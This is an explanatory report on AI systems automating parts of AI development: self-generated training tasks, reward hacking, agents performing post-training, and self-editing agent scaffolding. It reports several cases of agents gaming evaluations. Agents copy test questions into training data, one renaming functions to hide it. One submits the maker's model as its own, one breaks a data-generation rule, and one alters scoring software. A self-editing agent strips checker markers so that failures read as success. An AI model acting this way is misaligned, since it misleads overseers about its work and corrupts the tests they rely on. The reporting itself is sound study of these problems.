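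These were only 5% of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks that the paper lists. But AI agents also wrote 50,275 search questions, to be answered with a real search engine, so models wrote the instructions for about 64% of the tasks. Most of the rest were coding tasks from GitHub. DeepSeek's staff designed the procedure and chose which real tools to use. The paper reports steady gains as DeepSeek spent more on reinforcement learning, which by then cost over 10% as much as pretraining. Those gains come from training on all the tasks together, so they don't show whether gains from the self-made tasks alone would have levelled off.

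### The successors of 2026

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write better environments, which DeepSeek's procedure did not do. The model writes whole environments as code, including the scoring, and adds a hint to each one. The same model then attempts each environment with and without the hint, and its reward for writing the environment is the score with the hint minus the score without it. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if it is easy, because the model doesn't need the hint.

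At 30 billion parameters, this approach beat the best fixed set of environments by 5.3 points on average across eight tests. Late in one run, after 384 steps, the model was writing longer problems with more stages than at the start, so it hadn't run out of new things to practise. People set the code format, the reward for useful hints and the rules for rejecting broken environments. The model also drew on documents from a large pretraining collection, mostly written by humans, which the team found critical to its success.

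*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with human task-writers. It uses AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for things like payments and to-do lists. One copy of a model explores the apps, changes something, saves the result and describes it as a task. Another copy passes if it brings the apps to the same state. The first copy can also save intermediate states, so that the second gets partial credit for reaching them. Partial credit helps when every attempt in a group fails, because their scores can still differ. If failed attempts are equally likely to reach none, one or two of these states, the chance that eight failures all get the same score is about 0.05%, compared with 100% when every failure scores zero.

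| Training tasks | Success on AppWorld (30-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.2% |
| Written by the model | 59.7% |
| Written by people | 62.7% |
| Written by the model, then by people | 69.2% |

On AppWorld, the model's own tasks were almost as good as human ones, and using both was better than using either. Human tasks were better by wider margins in two other simulated worlds, 11 points in one of household chores and 7 in one of school science. The experiment replaced only part of the human work, because people had built the apps and written the rules for deciding whether two states match. But preparing AppWorld's original data took people five months, so even this partial replacement could save a lot of time.

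Two experiments with models that reason about images help explain why self-training levels off. In *Spatial-Zero* (2026), a model scored 50.5 when it kept improving at writing its own tasks and 48.6 when it reused its first batch. With new tasks from a task-writer that had stopped learning, it scored 48.9, hardly better than with the old batch. In *RemoteZero* (2026), gains faded by the sixth round on a fixed pool of questions but continued when the researchers kept doubling the pool. The extra questions came from an existing dataset, so this doesn't show that a model could have kept supplying its own.

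All of these systems depend on answers that can be checked fairly mechanically. For research reports and other open-ended work, *SCOPE* (2026) has models set themselves tasks and grade the answers against criteria specific to each task. It reports gains that carry over to other open-ended tasks. *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents entirely on synthetic tasks built around rubrics, and its largest model had the best overall results among recent open-weight agents. This is decent evidence that models can learn from self-made tasks even without clear right answers. Laboratories were slower to rely on such tasks, and in January 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, people still wrote most rubrics and laboratories mainly bought human-made data.

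A laboratory that lost all its task-writers could therefore keep training its models to program for a long time. Training its tax model would be harder. The model could write a rubric for judgement calls like the one about the van, but the rubric would contain the model's own reading of the law. If that reading were wrong, more training would make the error more consistent, much as majority voting did in R-Zero.

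### Who repairs a bad score?

Even a scoring rule written by a good accountant can have loopholes, and training with group scoring is very effective at finding them. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 64 times and succeeds only once, by finding the answer key. That attempt receives an advantage of $\sqrt{63}$, or about +7.9, the same as an honest solution would have received. Training then makes the model more likely to use the trick, and the average score rises as it would if the model were learning the job.

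Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to this kind of reward hacking. A model may search the web for the solution, or look through a project's later versions, where the bug is already fixed. The builders can block the website or delete the later versions, but then they have to see what the model tries next. One founder said this takes "many many iterations". Models have become less prone to reward hacking over the past year, but it remains a top concern for environment builders and buyers.

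To notice a trick like this, somebody has to compare what the model did with the task's purpose, which the designer often hasn't written down. Once people write it down, software can do more of the comparing.

Some of this checking is already automatic. The GitHub pipelines reject any task whose tests pass before the bug is fixed, so a model can't succeed by doing nothing. When *Absolute Zero* has the model write a program, it shows the model half the examples and tests the program on the rest, which makes it harder to pass by listing the answers. For its search questions, DeepSeek had an agent verify the reference answer and keep a question only if the other answers agents had proposed were demonstrably wrong.

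DeepSeek's environment-writing agent also rewrites its solution or its checking program when the solution fails the check, and repeats this until the two agree. This catches a checker that rejects good work, but not one that accepts bad work. A checker that accepts a few wrong answers and rejects the rest is more dangerous than one that accepts everything, because the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that pass. If every attempt passed, the model would learn nothing.

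Training the environment-writer creates another opportunity for reward hacking. In *SPADE*, the writer gets a higher reward when its hint is more useful, so in principle it could set a puzzle that only a password solves and put the password in the hint, which would teach the solver nothing useful. The team built in measures against reward hacking, an example of people repairing a reward rule.

There is much less public evidence of models doing the whole repair, from noticing that another model has exploited a rule to fixing the rule without creating a new loophole. An agent that reads every transcript could probably spot a copied answer key sooner than a person. It would be more likely to miss the misplaced figures in a tax return, unless somebody had told it that each figure must go in the right box.

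## Can AI agents carry out post-training without people?

A program can check the final sum on a tax return, but it can't check how well a model explains that sum to a worried customer, or whether the model was right to refuse to backdate a receipt. Laboratories train this kind of behaviour with older methods, which use worked examples and preferences between answers. People once produced nearly all of this material, but AI systems now produce much of it. In 2026 several teams went further and gave AI agents the entire job of post-training, from finding data to handing over a finished model.

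### Examples and preferences

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations. The model predicts the next token, as in pretraining, but it learns only from predicting the tokens in the answers. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to its 2022 paper.

Rankings are useful because seeing that one answer beats another is often easier than writing a good one. In preference learning, a rater compares answers A and B to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number $r$ such that

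$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. An answer ahead by 1 should win 73% of the time, and one ahead by 3 should win 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If three-quarters of accountants prefer a short letter about the van to a long one, the reward gap that best fits their choices is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

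The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to give answers that score highly. This way, a limited number of human comparisons can guide training on far more answers. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the main model directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### From raters to written rules

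The formula works just as well when an AI system chooses between A and B. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to follow them, and trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. These judgements replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human labels on a summarising task. Human judges preferred the model trained on AI feedback to one that had only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and they preferred the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time.

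A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" isn't much help in judging medical advice, so specialists write rubrics with more specific criteria. For HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, 262 doctors helped write criteria for 5,000 conversations. A language model can then check any number of answers against these criteria without further work from the doctors.

People's work has shifted from labelling answers to setting standards, and models now write some of the rubrics too. Choosing between two defensible standards is the part of this work that has moved least to models. For example, one firm would want a tax model to mention a deduction that the tax office might challenge, and another wouldn't. A laboratory could let a model decide, but the decision would reflect the preferences that model had picked up in its own training.

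### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do all of post-training on a small scale. Each agent had 28 jobs, one for each pairing of four base models of up to 4 billion parameters with seven tests. For each job, the agent got the base model, the target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, but no starter code or training data. It could use any method as long as it didn't train on the test questions, tamper with the scoring or submit a different model.

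In one of these jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma model to write short Python functions. The agent searched the web for a suitable dataset, wrote a filter to exclude the test problems, and started training on 203,000 examples. The run timed out after nearly six hours, a little over a third of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, found a missing file that was breaking the evaluation, and did one more run with 48 minutes left. Gemma went from solving none of the test problems to solving 37%. The agent had no human help, and its use of Claude cost $4.62.

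The best agent in March, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% over all the jobs. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the makers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The agent closed about a third of that gap, but this overstates what its training achieved, because base models often know an answer and give it in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised their average to 18.1%. The agent's lead over that figure came entirely from function calling, in which a model turns a request into a correctly written command for other software. On the other six tests combined, with the same weights as in the overall average, the agent's models did slightly worse than base models with examples in the prompt.

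Agents did beat the models' makers in three narrow cases. On function calling, one agent trained Gemma to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version, and another trained Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to 91%, against 84% for the official version. On a graduate-level science test, an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%, but with 448 questions, that difference could easily be luck. The function-calling results are real, but the agent only had to make Gemma good at one task, while Google had to make it good at many.

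The agents also cheated. A language model that audited the runs raised 23 flags against five agents, including 12 in 84 runs by the best-performing agent, the most of any. That agent copied test problems into its training data, and in one case it renamed the functions, which disguised the copying. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, gave up after several failed attempts and submitted the maker's finished model as its own. An agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it wasn't allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's programming interface, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. They gave flagged runs the base model's score, so the cheating that the auditor caught doesn't inflate the averages. But people had to work out what the auditor should look for, and they had already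 tightened the rules once, after an agent in an earlier version altered the scoring software.

### Was the problem execution or strategy?

The agents' weak results could mean that they carried out good plans badly, or that they had poor plans. Two later studies looked at these explanations.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) suspected that agents lacked the practical know-how that engineers pick up on the job, so they wrote it down as workflows, rules and scripts. The agent must read the test's scoring script before it settles on a data format, and do a short trial before a long training run. It does all training with one standard software package. After each round, it looks at 15 random answers, sorts the failures into data, training and formatting problems, and logs what it will try next.

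This raised the PostTrainBench average from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4 and from 12.1 to 19.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rules prevented some simple mistakes. When the team removed the rules about evaluation, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%.

It is harder to say how much the rules improved the final models. In Rank and colleagues' test, a GPT-5.4 agent without any rules averaged 20.2, three points below the equivalent agent here. The gain of 3.7 points therefore isn't much bigger than the difference between two teams measuring nearly the same thing. On one base model, an agent with every set of rules except the training ones scored 20.2, while an agent with no rules scored 26.7. Either the sets depend heavily on one another or the scores are noisy. Still, if the rules help even a little, people only have to write them down once.

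In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents planned their training in 1,338 PostTrainBench runs, comparing each training attempt with the next. They counted a new training method, data source or sequence of stages as a change of strategy, and anything smaller, such as a new learning rate, as an adjustment. Agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. The strategy they started with depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly started by fine-tuning all of the model's weights, whereas OpenAI's Codex mostly trained a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged.

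The team then tried to find out what would make an agent change course. They gave Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed each new version of the model. With these additions, the agent closed 75% of the gap to the maker's version on three tests, up from 49%. In the three runs the team examined closely, the agent adopted all 22 adjustments the reviewer suggested but none of the 21 changes of strategy. In the programming run, the reviewer recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The main agent wrote the scripts for it but never ran them, and trained 14 variants of SFT instead.

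Extra reasoning didn't help much either. On competition mathematics, about 14 million more tokens yielded one more solved problem out of 30. When a human reviewer persuaded the agent to change strategy before training started, it stuck to the new strategy just as firmly. Telling the agent mid-run to switch to a specific alternative did work. This beat the agent's own continuation from the same point on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points. When the team asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its existing strategy every time.

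Lim and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out a new strategy but don't decide to try one themselves. The experiment was small, with one forked run per test, and the researchers chose both when to switch and which method to switch to. Agents that changed methods on their own had mixed results, so sticking with SFT for ten hours may often be reasonable, and the study doesn't report how often human researchers switch. The reviewing agent and the human both named alternatives, but the reviewer offered advice while the human gave an order. An AI supervisor with the power to give orders might therefore have done as well as the human, but the team didn't test that.

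*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) describes software that automates switching between training methods. One agent consults a library distilled from more than 300 papers and lists methods that suit the task. Other agents pick a method, run it and analyse the result, changing one component at a time so that they can tell what made the difference. The system changed its training objective or data source between 37.5% of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, it averaged 39.0 on PostTrainBench and Claude Code averaged 31.7. On one base model, removing the planning step lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6. The system therefore doesn't need a person to tell it to try something else, although people designed the loop and wrote the papers in the library.

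The best general-purpose agent in the same comparison, Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 36.2. The gap to the makers has therefore narrowed a good deal since March, but very unevenly:

| Test (scores in %) | Examples in the prompt, no training | Best agent, March 2026 | *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
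| Short programs | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Medical advice | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Agents do worst relative to the makers in creative writing and competition mathematics. An AI judge grades creative writing by preference, but every mathematics answer is checkable, so the lack of a clear score can't be the whole explanation. Rank and colleagues had expected scores of around 30% to be fairly easy to reach, because an agent could get there by teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going much further would probably take reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models or new methods.

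### Four agents and four days

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder goal and provided far more computing power. Their agents had to produce a single model that was good at six things. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight high-end chips, worked for 104 hours on a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They could train on public data and their own models' output, but couldn't use a stronger model as a teacher. The researchers then scored the result on a second set of tests that the agents hadn't known about.

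| Hidden test (scores in %) | Base model | Agents' model | Alibaba's instruct version | Alibaba's reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Code | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
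| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

On average, the agents' model matched Alibaba's instruct version, the ordinary assistant model, within the margin of error. The two also scored about the same on the tests that the agents had worked with, 67.3 to 66.5. The agents' model was clearly worse at mathematics and logic but made up for this elsewhere, particularly on a multi-step task in which the model has to find and move objects in a simulated household. Without that task, it would trail the instruct version by 1.2 points on the hidden tests. Alibaba's reasoning version, which writes out its thinking before it answers, scored well above the agents' model.

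The agents reached this result by combining known methods. They started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on public examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. Next they averaged the weights of several agents' models, and finally they trained the merged model on its own shortest correct answers. Under the rules in force during the campaign, the best score among the final model's ancestors rose from 49.7 after the first stage to 61.7, 65.5 and 66.1 after the next three.

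One improvement required Agent 3 to diagnose a problem with its model. The agent read the answers that the model had failed to finish and found that many were stuck in a loop, repeating the same text. On most of the tests, the model always picked its most likely next token. During reinforcement learning it picked with some randomness, which usually breaks a loop, so it rarely looped and training had almost no loops to correct. The agent removed the randomness from a quarter of the training attempts. Attempts that looped then scored zero, less than any successful attempt in their group, so training made looping less likely. On a small check, loops fell from 86 to 18. With this change and a rebuilt set of problems, the model's full score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The other three agents adopted the fix within six hours of its first use.

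People gave no research advice during the campaign, but one message from the operator changed how the agents worked. The agents' instructions had left out the rule that the final result would be the team's best model. For almost 16 hours, they read some of one another's files but exchanged no notes or models. The operator then told them about the rule, and 56 seconds later an agent fetched a teammate's model. From hour 21 on, every new record came from combining several agents' training.

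The campaign cost about $11,800, of which $10,800 was for chips at rental prices and $1,074 was for the agents' use of Claude. Only 26 of the 500 jobs failed, so execution was no longer much of an obstacle. The agents passed 60 points within a day, then needed three more days to add about seven. Zhou and colleagues attributed the slowdown mainly to a lack of different ideas. Within an hour, all four agents had chosen the same public collection as their main source of training data, and they looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available. Agent 3 later tried other data, but dropped it after the resulting model scored about 55, when the agents' best was near 62. The agents' ideas may have been similar because all four were copies of one model.

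The agents also rarely checked whether the answers they trained on were correct, though they were good at noticing data in the wrong format or puzzles that were too easy. One agent wrote that some of the answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

The campaign also relied on earlier human work. Zhou and colleagues built the system that ran the jobs and supplied starter code that scored 36.4 with no further research. Between campaigns, they improved the tools by reading logs to find what had slowed the agents down. Earlier versions of the system had made agents fill in a form for each recipe and wait for approval, which hindered stronger agents more than it helped them. This doesn't quite contradict *AutoTrainess*, where an explicit procedure helped a weaker model more than a stronger one.

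### How much like a laboratory is this?

PostTrainBench probably understates what agents could do inside a laboratory. It gives each agent ten hours on one chip, while official post-training takes thousands of chip-hours, and each agent has to build everything from scratch. *Athanor* used about 3,100 chip-hours and got much closer to a professional result. But it also had a newer model, better tools, starter code and four agents working together, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Extra time alone probably wasn't enough, because when Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs, the agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

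In other respects the tests are easier than the real job. All of the models are small, and other people have already worked out and published how to post-train them. Much of the public reasoning data in *Athanor* came from stronger models, so the agents benefited from those models even though they couldn't call one. The comparison is fair because Alibaba also used larger models to train its small ones, but a laboratory training the strongest model in the world has no stronger one to copy. It also can't run hundreds of trials at full scale. An agent that sticks to a poor strategy wastes an afternoon on one chip in PostTrainBench, but could waste weeks in a large training run.

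The makers' versions also have to do things that these tests don't measure, such as answering in many languages and refusing dangerous requests. An agent that gained ten points on function calling could have made the model behave much worse toward users without lowering its score. Agents could probably now do most of the tax model's fine-tuning on their own, provided that the tests already included the accountants' standards.

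Laboratories also use test scores to guide their work. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, part of a course on post-training, bases every training decision in the course on benchmark scores, including which version to release. Agents can use such scores as well as people can, but they sometimes cheat to raise them. Lim and colleagues ran their experiments on the older Opus 4.6 partly because newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, either gave erratic results or contaminated their training data, for example with test questions. The result of *Athanor* is more believable because the agents couldn't alter the scoring and didn't know about the second set of tests. A laboratory that handed its post-training to agents would need a person or another system to keep tests hidden from them and write new ones when the old ones leaked.

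## Who designs the scaffolding that turns a model into an agent?

The agents that post-trained a model in *Athanor* worked inside software that people had built and kept improving between campaigns. Every agent needs this kind of software, called scaffolding, because a language model on its own only produces text and can't open a file, press a button or remember earlier sessions. Changing the scaffolding probably takes fewer resources than changing any other part of the chain, because it requires no training, so it is an obvious place for AI systems to start improving AI systems.

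### One task through the loop

Suppose a plumber asks an agent to file her tax return. The scaffolding sends the model a prompt with her request, some rules and a description of the available tools. One tool reads files, another does sums, and a third types into the tax office's website. The model can use them only by writing a tool call, a line of text in an agreed format, such as an instruction to open April's bank statement. The scaffolding recognises the format, opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next call.

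The scaffolding has to send everything because the model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so its only information about the plumber is the text it receives. That text has a maximum length, called the context window. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a window of 175,000 tokens is full after 87 steps, and a year of receipts could easily take more. When the window is full, the scaffolding can delete the oldest messages, but the agent may then lose the fact that the plumber also uses her van for school runs. It can have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which is known as compaction. Or it can give the model a file for notes and let it decide what to write there.

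Eventually the website rejects the return because a reference number is missing. The scaffolding passes the error message to the model, which tries again. Somebody has to decide how many times it may retry, whether it stops when it reports that it is finished or only after a separate check passes, and whether it may submit the return without the plumber's approval. Most of these decisions take only a few lines of code to implement.

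### Thirty points from better memory

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test by the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize, show how much such decisions can matter. In each of the test's small puzzle games, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, chooses among the legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number needed by people new to the game, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard harness.

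The better setup dates from July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, describes how staff read through the failed games of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model seemed to work out each game from scratch at every move. The cause was the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so the limit left room for at most 42 grids.

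OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used both settings to train its models and run its products.

ARC Prize at first replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder. It later began reporting a second official result, from a "provider adapter" that uses each company's memory features. OpenAI designed its own memory features, but ARC Prize runs the evaluations itself, using its own public code, so The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right to call the adapted harness OpenAI's. The adapter changes what the model remembers, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter gives hints about the games.

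ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a more detailed comparison for GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2. Its best score was 62.7% on the standard harness, which cost about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, which cost about $19,000. On the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain over the standard harness's 35.2% presumably came from keeping a better history of the game.

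People found this improvement by reading logs and getting suspicious. But the change was just two settings, so a program that tried different harnesses and kept the best might well have found it too.

### Agents that edit their own code

The best-known program of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic collaborators. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead.

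Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that keeps an archive of agents, starting with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A model studies a task that the agent failed and suggests an improvement, which the agent then makes by rewriting its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works, even if it scores worse than its parent.

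Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds without changing the underlying model's weights. The best agent solved 50.0% of the problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Picking the best of many agents flatters the winner, but not by nearly enough to explain this. On a test of 200 SWE-bench problems, an agent that truly solves 20% has a standard error of

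$$\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/200}\approx 2.8\text{ points}.$$

By luck alone, the best of 80 such agents would score about 2.4 standard errors too high, at around 27%. The edits offer a fairly ordinary explanation for the other 23 points. The agents gained a tool for viewing part of a file, more precise editing, a record of failed attempts, and a step that generates several solutions and picks the best. A competent engineer could have added any of these, and engineers building other agents had already thought of some.

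The archive matters because a poor agent sometimes leads to a good one. When the researchers made the system build only on its latest version, it did much worse. The researchers also designed the archive and the rule for picking parents, and the agents couldn't edit either. People chose the benchmarks, the underlying models and the number of rounds.

But the agents could sometimes get around the scoring. In one experiment, Sakana AI tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. One agent removed the markers that the checking code looked for, so the code reported success.

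An agent can make a large gain without the archive. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, also from 2025, reports that an agent with basic coding tools raised its score from 17% to 53% by editing itself. The score was for a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose problems people had checked. People again supplied the test and the starting tools.

Later work has mostly tried to improve the search. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts how good its successors will be. Their system therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. It beat earlier self-improving agents with less computing time, and one of its agents, running on GPT-5, matched the best human-designed coding agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench. People again chose the benchmark and the underlying models, and they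 also devised the new rule for choosing which agents to build on.

In *AEvo*, AI also takes over some of that work. One agent proposes candidates, while a second reads the record of past attempts and edits the procedure that produces new ones. On tests of agents and reasoning, AEvo scored 26% higher in relative terms than the strongest comparable search method. It set new records on three open-ended problems with the same number of attempts as competing methods. People still chose the problems, the number of attempts and the division of labour between the two agents.

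*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a harness that improves itself as the agent plays. It completed two earlier games about as efficiently as a hand-crafted harness. *SIA-W* edits the scaffolding and then also trains the model's weights, which added 16 percentage points on a legal test.

Each of these searches is limited by its test, because the score can't show which of two agents is better if both get every problem right. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) calls this the usual limit on agents that edit their own code, and presents a method for improving past it, developed with researchers from NVIDIA and the company Flower Labs. The best models have now reached this limit on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a harder successor for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas, so people are still writing at least this test.

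### Will models make scaffolding unnecessary?

The work that goes into scaffolding might be temporary. On one view, scaffolding mostly makes up for things models do badly, so each better model makes some of it redundant. Early users of language models got better answers by prompting them to think step by step, and reasoning models now do so without the prompt. If the rest of the scaffolding becomes redundant too, it won't matter much who designs it.

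*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) covers a year in which developers built "refinement loops" around commercial models. In these loops, software has the model propose a solution, checks it and sends back the errors. In December 2025, Poetiq's loop raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test that preceded the game-based ARC-AGI-3. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 54% without a refinement loop.

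Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, when Zeng, Wang and colleagues presented an elaborate harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema on the public games, though the team reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The same model had scored only 38.3% with OpenAI's two memory settings.

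GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9% with little more than those memory settings. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes contained a code-like shorthand for the objects, rules and planned moves in each game. Astra apparently did on its own much of what Schema had made the older model do. The comparison isn't exact, because Astra's score comes from a hidden set of games that is somewhat easier than the public one.

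| Model | Score on plain harness | Score on fuller harness | What the fuller harness adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and compaction |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 95.35% | Schema |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | An open-source agent toolkit |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | OpenAI's memory features |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Google's memory features |
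| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | OpenAI's memory features |

The figures for Opus 5 come from Strands Agents, which makes the toolkit, and those for Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 come from Faisal. The plain-harness column shows that models are getting better at coping with bad memory. On the hidden games, the best score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 81.2%. The other column shows that good memory still helps even very strong models a lot. A clever model can take better notes, but it can't recall a move it never wrote down once the harness has deleted it. As long as weights stay fixed during a task, something outside the model has to store what happened.

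Memory features also aren't quite separate from the model. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that discards the reasoning runs them in conditions they weren't trained for. OpenAI is also still working on the software. *GPT-6 Astra* announced an update to the Codex harness alongside the new model. The new model and updated harness together completed tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination.

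Careful engineering still compensates for much of a weaker model's disadvantage. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, running an open model for nine hours on a single chip with no internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, so they aren't lost when the context window fills up. Frieder also had to compress the model to fit the chip, and trained one submission with reinforcement learning. He credits the result to the combination of many such choices rather than any single component. The result is consistent with the post-training experiments, where written procedures helped a weaker model more than a stronger one.

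Scaffolding that contains a person's strategy for one particular task seems to become obsolete soonest. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize excludes such harnesses from its official results. It wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the harness.

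Models can now write much of this task-specific software themselves. In another harness, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check those predictions against the screen. It built a different set of tools for each game. People supplied the sandbox where the code ran, but they didn't tell the model that it would need to predict patrols.

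If a laboratory's scaffolding engineers quit, its agents could probably keep writing tools and tuning memory settings for any task with a decent test, but someone would still have to set the rules about what an agent may do. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, so it is most useful when someone has set up the situation to require no wisdom. For the plumber, that could mean a rule that the agent must show her the return before filing it. A search that scores agents only on accepted returns could drop this rule, because asking her takes time and never raises the score, so someone has to put the rule where the agent can't edit it.

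## What has driven improvements in computer vision?

The plumber's agent also has to read her receipts, many of which are photographs. Most current models that accept pictures have three parts, as *LRCP* (2026) describes. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts those lists into tokens, and a language model uses the tokens to produce a response.

### From pixels to tokens

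Google's Gemma 3 is a typical case, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its dimensions. The encoder divides each 896-by-896-pixel picture into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. The software then averages the vectors in each four-by-four block of patches, leaving 256. The projector turns these into tokens placed alongside the words of the user's question.

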